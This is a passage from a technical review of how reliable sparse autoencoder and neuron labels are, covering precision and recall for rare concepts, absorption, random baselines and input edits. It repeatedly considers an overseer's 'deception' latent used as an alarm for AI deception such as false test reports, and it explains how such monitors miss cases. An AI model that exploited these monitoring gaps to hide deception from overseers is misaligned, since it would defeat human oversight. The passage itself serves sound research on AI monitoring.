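| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a label had little effect on simulation and detection scores. But a new random draw of passages from the same corpus changed most latents' scores so much that the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as often as expected by chance. Fuzzing scores changed a lot even when only the wording of the label changed. This is hard to reconcile with the good agreement between fuzzing scores and human ratings, unless fuzzing was more repeatable in Paulo and colleagues' set-up.

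Across four corpora, the average detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. But an overseer who sets up an alarm relies on one latent, and an average over the whole dictionary doesn't show how well that latent's label predicts when it is active.

### Precision and recall

Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which a feature is active and $C$ the set to which the concept applies. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|A\cap C|}{|A|+|C|}.$$

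Precision is high if the feature is active only when the concept is present. Recall, also called sensitivity, is high if the feature is active whenever the concept is present. $F_1$ is high only if both are. Some papers treat the label as a detector of the feature's activity, rather than the feature as a detector of the concept, which swaps the meanings of "precision" and "recall".

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, and inactive on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

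| Label | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Someone who sees only the pictures that activate the neuron can't tell whether "pet" or "animal" is the better label, because all three pictures fit both. Top-activating examples therefore provide no evidence about recall, since they leave out every input on which the feature is inactive. They don't establish precision either, because they show only the strongest activations.

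Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring a label by making correct labels worse. They randomly removed half of the inputs that a label covered, or added as many wrong inputs as there were right ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, $F_1$, the overlap of $A$ and $C$ divided by their union, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, as researchers usually do for simulation. It fell for only 60% of neurons when the label became too broad, and the AUC fell for 59%.

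Most failures happened because features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 10,000, and someone broadens its correct label to cover twice as many tokens. The feature is inactive on half of the tokens that fit the new label, but these make up only 0.01% of all inactive tokens, so a score based on the error rate among inactive tokens hardly changes. The detection score that van der Ben and colleagues used is an AUC computed on top-activating and random passages. It was the most stable of the three scores, but it may still fail to penalise a label that is much too broad.

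### A rare concept in a balanced test

The same arithmetic affects precision. Suppose a concept occurs in 1 token in 10,000, and a feature is active on 90% of those tokens and on 0.1% of all others. The table compares a balanced test with 10 million tokens of ordinary text.

| | Balanced test | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the concept | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens without it | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
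| Correct activations | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 1 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 99.9% | 8% |

The feature behaves identically in both columns, and only the proportion of tokens with the concept differs. If $\pi$ is that proportion, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For half of the activations in ordinary text to be correct, the false-alarm rate $f$ would have to be about 0.009%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, researchers would need to test about 33,000 tokens without the concept and find no false alarms.

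Researchers who balance a test by the feature's activity, rather than by the concept, can overestimate recall in the same way. Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 that did not, although they note that activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text. Suppose a latent is active on 1 passage in 10,000, and its label fits 90% of those passages and 0.1% of the others. In a balanced test, the label would correctly predict whether the latent is active for about 95% of the passages. But in ordinary text, the latent would be active on only 8% of the passages that fit its label, so an alarm based on the latent would miss the other 92%.

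### Labels that failed on other text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave the first clear warning that a label based on one corpus may not fit another. It examined the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in each of four corpora. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each corpus alone would have suggested a clear but different label. On average, the neurons studied had 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora.

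Random directions in the activations seemed as meaningful as individual neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the layout of BERT's activations, where similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be alike. Each corpus also occupies its own region, so the same direction picks out a different group of similar sentences in each one. Annotator error also contributed.

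Two years later, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* measured precision and recall directly for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure recall, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each in a sentence. To measure precision, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the label. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the text that fit their labels, and only 50% of the text that activated them fit the labels. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence but active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The average $F_1$ was 0.56, and the correlation between $F_1$ and simulation score was −0.1.

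These labels had scored well because each simulation score used only ten passages, the five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The test can catch this mistake only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If 1 passage in 1,000 does, the test has about a 0.5% chance of catching it. Searching for text that fits the label would reveal the mistake immediately.

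### Sensitivity without a label

When a feature is inactive on text that fits its label, either the label is too broad or the feature misses cases it should cover. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these possibilities by leaving the label out. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write 10 similar ones, and measured the share of new passages that also activated the feature.

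In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B, most latents did well. But of the 1,347 latents with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages written by a language model, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Tian and colleagues checked that these failures were not due to poor writing by the language model. People who did not know where each passage came from judged 79% of the new passages that had not activated a latent "indistinguishable" from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

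Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those of a million. These averages are probably too high because the study left out rare latents and those that often stopped responding when the researchers shortened the passages. Together, these two groups made up 79% of the latents in the largest dictionaries.

High sensitivity also doesn't confirm a label. A latent for stories of betrayal may be labeled "deception" and still be active on every new story of betrayal that the language model writes.

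In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases instead of new passages to study SAEs for GPT-2 that keep only the $K$ largest strengths. As dictionaries grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents, and $K$ grew with them, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common latents stayed at 0.956 or above. When the researchers varied the two separately, raising $K$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, but dictionary size made little difference.

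With a larger $K$, more latents have strengths close to the cutoff, so a small change in wording can push one below it. The latents nearest the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Some of these losses may be correct, since a latent for the word "dog" should switch off when a paraphrase uses "hound".

The two studies disagree about the cause. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries and higher sensitivity when more latents were active at once. Their largest dictionaries had no fixed $K$, and they averaged over rare and common latents, which may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues call a latent rare if it is active between 0.5% and 5% of the time. Their averages leave out rarer latents, such as one for a concept that occurs in 1 token in 10,000.

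### Splitting and absorption

A latent can also have low recall because of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one broad latent. For example, a small SAE dictionary might have one latent for deception, while a larger one has separate latents for fraud, false alibis and hidden affairs. If each covers a different 30% of deception cases with no false alarms, each has an $F_1$ of 0.46, but an alarm that monitors all three has an $F_1$ of 0.95. An overseer who found only the fraud latent and labeled it "deception" would miss 70% of cases.

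In feature absorption, a broad latent remains but does not activate in some cases that a more specific latent covers. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" latent that is inactive on text about algebra because an "algebra" latent is active instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation for algebra text is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for mathematics in general and one for what is specific to algebra. If an SAE uses a latent for each direction, both have strength 1 and the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single latent that points along the sum reconstructs the same activation with strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only $\sqrt{2}\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours an "algebra" latent that includes the general direction, and the "math" latent is then not needed on algebra text.

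*A is for Absorption* (2024) studied both problems using the first letters of words, because nobody disputes which letter a word begins with. Some latents appeared to track a particular letter but were inactive on certain words that begin with it, because another latent carried that information. Precision and recall varied widely, and no SAE in the study identified first letters as well as a linear probe did. Adjusting the SAEs' settings reduced this absorption but did not eliminate it.

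*Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same task to count split features. Researchers find the latent that best predicts a letter, then add another latent and count a split if $F_1$ rises by more than 0.03. The method needs a complete list of correct answers, which exists for spelling but not for deception.

Absorption is particularly hard to notice from examples that activate a latent. Every passage that activates the "math" latent is about mathematics, so the label looks accurate. If a coding model had a separate latent for false test reports, that latent could absorb those cases from a "deception" latent in the same way. An alarm based on the "deception" latent would then miss false test reports, which are the cases that matter most in coding.

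### Matching groups of latents to human annotations

If a concept can be spread over several latents, a fair test has to consider groups. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, start with human annotations and search for latents that fit them. One of their datasets consists of bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as a cone-shaped bill. They record only whether each latent is on or off for each photograph, and then build a group for each attribute:

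1. Choose the latent whose active photographs best match those with the attribute.
2. Set aside the photographs with the attribute that this latent covers.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the remaining photographs with the attribute, and count the group as active whenever any member is.
4. Repeat until another latent would no longer raise the group's $F_1$, or the group has three members.

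To choose each latent, they recommend a version of $F_1$ that gives more weight to precision, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}.$$

Precision matters more at this stage because later latents can add photographs that the first one missed but cannot remove its false alarms. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly. Latent 1 is active on 60 of them and no others, while latent 2 is active on 95 of them and 50 others. Latent 2 has a slightly higher $F_1$ (0.78 against 0.75), but latent 1 has a much higher $F_{0.5}$ (0.88 against 0.70), so the procedure picks latent 1. It then looks for latents that cover the other 40 photographs. If latent 3 is active on 35 of those and on 15 photographs without striped bellies, latents 1 and 3 together have an $F_1$ of 0.90. If the next candidate would add 3 correct photographs and 20 wrong ones, $F_1$ would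 fall to 0.84, so the search stops.

Groups matched the annotations better than single latents did for every type of SAE in the study. When the researchers allowed up to 20 latents per group, the groups for half of the bird attributes contained no more than five. But the groups did considerably worse than linear probes trained on the same activations.

How the latents are combined also matters. Klotz and colleagues illustrate splitting with one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Detecting a striped belly requires both to be active, but their procedure treats a group as active when either member is, so the group would also respond to striped wings and plain bellies. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a group as active only when all its members are. They prove that such groups are limited too,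 because in an SAE that uses ReLU, a latent that is active at two points is also active everywhere on the line between them. If an honest report falls between two kinds of lie in the space of activations, a group that requires all its members to be active cannot cover both kinds without also covering the honest report, although a group that requires only one active member can.

### Why larger dictionaries match better by chance

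A larger dictionary makes a chance match more likely, as it does when matching latents to voxels. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs have an attribute, and each latent is active on 10 photographs at random. On average, a latent is active on only 0.1 photographs that have the attribute, but the search keeps the latent with the highest $F_1$. That $F_1$ averages 0.14 with 128 latents and 0.23 with 4,096.

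Klotz and colleagues found the same trend in untrained SAEs, whose scores rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. They therefore ran the same search on an untrained SAE of the same size and subtracted its score from the trained SAE's score. After this correction, larger dictionaries did not always score higher. On the bird photographs, with activations from the vision model CLIP, one of the four types of SAE scored highest with only 256 latents and another with only 512.

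The correction removes the average effect of luck, but it does not show which matches are lucky. For the rare attribute "purple underparts", none of the four photographs that most activated the matched latents showed the attribute. Researchers could also choose the latents using half of the photographs and score them on the other half, where a chance match would probably disappear.

Some matches were wrong for other reasons. The four pictures that most activated the latent matched to "sports ball" were all about tennis, and one showed no ball. For "orange upperparts", three of the top four birds were orange underneath. Errors in the annotations can also lower the score of a good match. For example, one photograph of a bird with a striped breast was not annotated as showing one.

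Klotz and colleagues warn that even a good match is only a correlation, and they also tested matches by editing single attributes in photographs. Without such edits, a high score shows only that the label applies to the same sampled inputs that activate the latent. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between separating a concept from everything else in the data and matching it throughout the space of possible activations. A latent can separate the concept perfectly in the data and still be active across large regions of that space where the data contain no examples. Paraphrases and generated passages add only inputs much like those already in the sample. None of these scores measures whether the latent relates to other latents as the concept relates to other concepts, and none would change if the network's later layers ignored the latent entirely.

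## Random networks and random dictionaries as baselines

A high label score is evidence that a network has learned a feature only if the score would have been lower had the network not learned it. To check this, researchers remove the structure they hope to have found and repeat the analysis. The resulting score is the null baseline. Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE as their baseline, and researchers have since used null baselines for most of the usual measures of features.

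### What a baseline can rule out

Suppose 90% of the latents that reflect something learned pass a test of their labels. If only 5% of latents pass when nothing has been learned, passing multiplies the odds that a latent reflects learning by 18. If 85% pass in that case, passing multiplies the odds by only 1.06, and the test is nearly worthless.

Such checks are older than SAEs. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers and found that some methods still produced much the same maps. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for probes in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. If a probe learns arbitrary labels almost as well as parts of speech, its success on parts of speech may come from memorising words.

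What a baseline can rule out depends on what researchers randomise.

| Baseline | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Random network weights | What the network learned | The text and the architecture |
| A dictionary with frozen random parts | Some of what the SAE learned | The trained network and the text |
| Shuffled matches between two SAEs | The correspondence between their latents | Both SAEs and the network |

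### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues used the first kind of baseline in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model that differed in their weights and token embeddings.

| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
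|---|---|---|
| Trained | As trained | As trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | As trained |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random in the same way |
| Before training | As at the start of training | As at the start of training |
| Noise control | As trained | A new random vector each time a token appears |

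The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had a language model label them, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Detection scores and measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations followed a similar pattern.

In the smallest models, the randomised versions did score lower than the trained one. The gap may have narrowed in larger models because their dictionaries were larger. Each dictionary had 64 latents per activation dimension, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionaries had room for a separate latent for every token. Heap and colleagues likewise suggest that latents in larger SAEs are more specific and therefore easier to describe.

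A further measure did separate trained networks from random ones. For each latent, the researchers took the passages that activated it most and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t ,$$

is 0 if the latent is active only on "lied", and 2 bits if its activation is spread evenly over "lied", "fraud", "bluff" and "alibi". In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised models it was lower and did not rise.

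High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, because the noise control also had high entropy. In that control, a token had no fixed vector, so no latent could respond to it consistently. A latent with high entropy and an accurate label is a better candidate for an abstract feature, although betrayal stories also contain many different words.

An overseer could use this baseline by repeating the labelling on a randomised copy of the model. If the copy also has latents labelled "deception" with good scores, those latents probably respond to words such as "lied" and "fraud". The overseer would then have reason to suspect that the trained model's "deception" latent does the same.

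### Why random networks have features to label

Text already has a structure that a random network can preserve. Suppose the inputs to a layer are sparse combinations of directions, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ has few large entries and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\epsilon} .$$

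The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the same sparse features $\mathbf{z}$ are still there for an SAE to find.

Random networks may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through an untrained two-layer network and trained SAEs on its outputs. The SAEs could reconstruct them from few latents even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. The researchers don't know which of the two effects explains the results for Pythia.

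A defender of SAEs can therefore say that they describe random networks correctly. A latent labelled "the word 'the'" is active on that word, including in new examples, even though the network has not learned to do anything with the feature. On this view, the label score tests only when a latent is active, and it is a mistake to treat it as evidence of a learned computation. Heap and colleagues agree that SAEs can find learned features in trained models, but they object to inferring this from average label scores.

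The results also depend on the domain and the model. Heap and colleagues cite a study of one-layer transformers in which label scores did separate trained from random weights, and a study of chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models. They suggest that rare concepts in language often correspond to rare words, which a random network keeps apart without training. A chess concept such as a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces, depends instead on how several pieces are arranged.

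A false test report is more like the fork, since no single word identifies it. A random network would be unlikely to yield a latent that detects such reports, so the baseline is most useful for concepts of this kind.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

The second kind of baseline tests the SAE instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues first tested whether SAEs can recover known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time, each with a random strength. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at once, to match the data.

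The researchers tested four designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, BatchTopK lets that number vary between activations in a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. All features were equally common in the simpler setting, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about 1 activation in 300,000 to 1 in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

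| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With unequal frequencies, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, even though one recovered about five times as many features as the others.

Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, which partly explains the high score. With the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity. The rest of the explained variance must come largely from latents that match no true feature, since 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions can be combined to approximate almost any vector.

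This is a problem for rare concepts. A feature present in 1 in 10,000 activations would be less common than 65% of the features in this experiment. If each design recovered features strictly in order of frequency, even TopK would miss it.

TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that recovery is possible in principle. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's advantage extends to language models, because TopK dictionaries with frozen parts did about as well as fully trained ones on real activations. But on a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. Its average best cosine similarity was 0.64 or 0.83, depending on how many latents could be active, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for the other designs.

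### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so for real activations Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parameters held at or near their random starting values. In one version, the direction of every latent was fixed. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. In a third, only the thresholds and the directions could change. The encoder weights, which largely determine when a latent is active, stayed random.

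The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although its directions had hardly moved.

In the main results, baselines scored 0.87 on label accuracy, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Here, probing means predicting a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single most informative latent, and causal editing means changing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Not all the baseline scores come from the same baseline, as the full results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B show.

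| | Fully trained | Frozen directions | Soft-frozen directions | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The differences in probing also look larger when measured from chance (0.50). A frozen encoder reaches 0.64, so its advantage over chance is about 62% of the trained SAE's.

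The soft-frozen version also leaves latents much more room to learn than its name suggests. A latent can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, the best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would typically reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that a given true direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any random start, but a latent can be useful without matching the true direction exactly.

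The frozen encoder is the most direct test for labels, because a label describes when a latent is active and the other two versions could still learn that. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had a label accuracy above 0.7, so the near match on labels does not hold for this baseline.

Even so, 30% is a lot for latents with random encoders, and some of their labels were quite abstract. Random directions in BERT seemed as meaningful as neurons partly because similar texts lie close together, and the same may explain this result. An overseer who finds a latent with a sensible label may be looking at a group of similar texts rather than a unit the network uses.

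Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, but don't reject the method. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap for each measure. For the deception alarm, only the gap on deception matters, because an average over professions, news topics and programming languages could hide the fact that the deception latent does no better than the best one from a random dictionary.

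### Whether the same features come back

If an SAE finds the network's own units, a retrained SAE should find them again. Researchers can test this by changing the random initialization, dictionary size, data or SAE design and checking which latents reappear.

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data from different random starts often learn different features. Leask and colleagues argued the same year that SAEs don't find a single correct set of features ("canonical units") that is independent of the dictionary's size.

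The design can also impose a structure of its own, as Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, explain. Take an SAE that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, all of length 1 and with no offset. Suppose two latents are active with strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$ and rebuild the activation exactly, so that $\mathbf{x} = z_1\mathbf{d}_1 + z_2\mathbf{d}_2$. The encoder calculates the first strength as

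$$\mathbf{d}_1\cdot\mathbf{x} = z_1 + (\mathbf{d}_1\cdot\mathbf{d}_2)\,z_2 .$$

This equals $z_1$ only if $\mathbf{d}_1\cdot\mathbf{d}_2 = 0$. The design therefore pushes latents that are active together towards perpendicular directions, even if the network's own directions for those concepts overlap. SAEs with separate encoders or offsets are less constrained, so they can divide the same activations differently.

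*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds (2026)* tests whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its match in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained from a different random seed. In three settings with vision models, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed. When the researchers shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so the original passes are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the share that passed ranged from 11% to 70% across settings.

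Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the best case that stable units exist. They assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, and that these directions occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that any smaller dictionary describing the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one input. They also prove that, with the right sparsity, larger dictionaries should recover more and more of the true features, starting with the most common.

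To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. Principal components, the directions of greatest variance, mostly did not match.

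The theory can also explain some unstable latents as mixtures. One latent in the dictionary of 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the *Transformers* franchise. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these. Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and came back in larger ones. This stopped when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents at once as the largest. Splitting may therefore result partly from too strict a limit on how many latents can be active at once.

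These results are compatible with the instability others found, because common features can be stable while rare ones are not. Deception may be too rare in ordinary text for its features to be stable. Matched latents can also still differ on many inputs, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Recurrence alone is not evidence of learning, because the word-like features of a random network come from the text and would presumably recur as well.

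### The return to neurons

A neuron can't be an artefact of an SAE, because the network computes with it. Researchers moved away from studying individual neurons because many neurons seem to have several unrelated meanings. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In late 2026 several researchers argued that this move was a mistake, at least for current models. Cammarata now thinks the classic examples were misread. Almost no neurons were easy to interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, the vision model behind much of the early evidence. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining confusion to neurons that extend to neighbouring meanings during training. One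 neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy".

The examples that activate this neuron would look unrelated to someone who had not watched it develop. But the explanation makes labels easier to defend after the fact, because people can often find some link between two meanings. Cammarata accepts that the estimated share of neurons with a single function also depends on how many weak activations the estimate includes.

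Tigges and colleagues tested neurons by what they contribute. In a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A judge given a neuron's description could also distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A random network couldn't produce a result like the first, since it predicts text badly whatever is removed. The second result has the usual problem that random text is an easy contrast.

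Other studies, using different methods, also support neurons as units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAEs. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. The "John" neuron, for example, has two kinds of input but adds the same thing for both.

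On the other side, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, a vision model from 2012, principal components were both more complete and easier to understand than neurons. This may not apply to newer architectures. More recently, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron were easy to describe, an overseer would have far more of them to read.

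Using neurons also leaves most of the overseer's question unanswered. A neuron labelled "deception" is certainly part of the network, but it could respond to betrayal instead, or to a pattern people have no word for. If deception is spread over many neurons, the overseer has to combine them, and a trained combination is a probe, with the usual risk of confounds. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) avoided training by choosing neurons from their descriptions, their strongest examples and their outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

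## Changing the input or the feature

A feature thought to represent deception can outperform every baseline and still respond to betrayal instead. To tell which concept it responds to, researchers have to either change one property of the input and record whether the feature responds, or change the feature and record what happens to the output.

Changing the input tests whether a feature generalises as the concept does. Changing the feature gives evidence about its role by showing how later layers use it. A feature can pass either test and fail the other. Similarly, heating a room raises a thermometer's reading, but raising the reading doesn't heat the room. Turning up a thermostat's dial heats the room, but the dial doesn't measure the temperature.

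### Photographs that differ in one attribute

Klotz and colleagues used edited photographs to check the groups of latents they had matched to human annotations. An image-editing model changed one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, while keeping its pose and background. After filtering out failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images. Another 2,534 pairs show everyday scenes with and without one kind of object, such as umbrellas.

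Let $g(x)$ be 1 if any latent in an attribute's group is active on photograph $x$, and 0 otherwise. If $\hat{x}$ is the edited photograph, the signed responses for the added and the removed attribute are

$$\delta_{\text{add}} = g_{\text{add}}(\hat{x}) - g_{\text{add}}(x), \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = g_{\text{rem}}(\hat{x}) - g_{\text{rem}}(x).$$

The score is the average of $\delta_{\text{add}}$ minus the average of $\delta_{\text{rem}}$. Suppose 100 edits replace a solid breast with a spotted one. If the "spotted" group switches on in 60 pairs and off in 5, its average is 0.55. If the "solid" group switches off in 50 and on in 10, its average is −0.40, and the score is 0.95 out of a possible 2. For the scenes, where the edits only remove objects, the maximum is 1.

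Editing the input can expose errors that annotations miss. For example, the latent matched to "sports ball" seemed to respond to tennis in general. If an edit removes the ball but leaves the court and racket, a tennis latent stays active and adds nothing to the score.

Trained SAEs scored well above zero, while an untrained SAE and random activations scored close to zero on both sets of photographs. Three measures from earlier work did not reliably separate these cases, and one gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

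Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for the bird photographs, the match improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response score peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. For the scenes, the response score fell at the largest sizes for three of the four SAE designs. The decline was milder for DINOv2, another vision model, and one design improved with size on the birds. A larger dictionary may contain more latents that correlate with an attribute in ordinary photographs, such as those for a species that usually has it, and an edit breaks that correlation.

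The edits also switched groups on or off for attributes they weren't meant to change, in 21% of cases for the birds and 12% for the scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but they would be high if the groups were used as alarms. Some of this switching may come from imperfect edits, since a blind recheck rejected about 11% of a sample of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

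### Reasoning without the telltale words

In a similar experiment on text, researchers can add the words that usually accompany a concept without adding the concept, or keep the concept and change the words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did both for latents that seemed to represent reasoning.

They first used a common method to find such latents. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they compared activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary web text and kept the 100 latents whose activations differed most. Then they took the words or short phrases that most activated each latent and inserted a few of them into passages of web text. They measured the effect by Cohen's $d$, the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation. Averaged over the 14 combinations in their main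 results, the latents divide as follows.

| Effect of the inserted words | Cohen's $d$ | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

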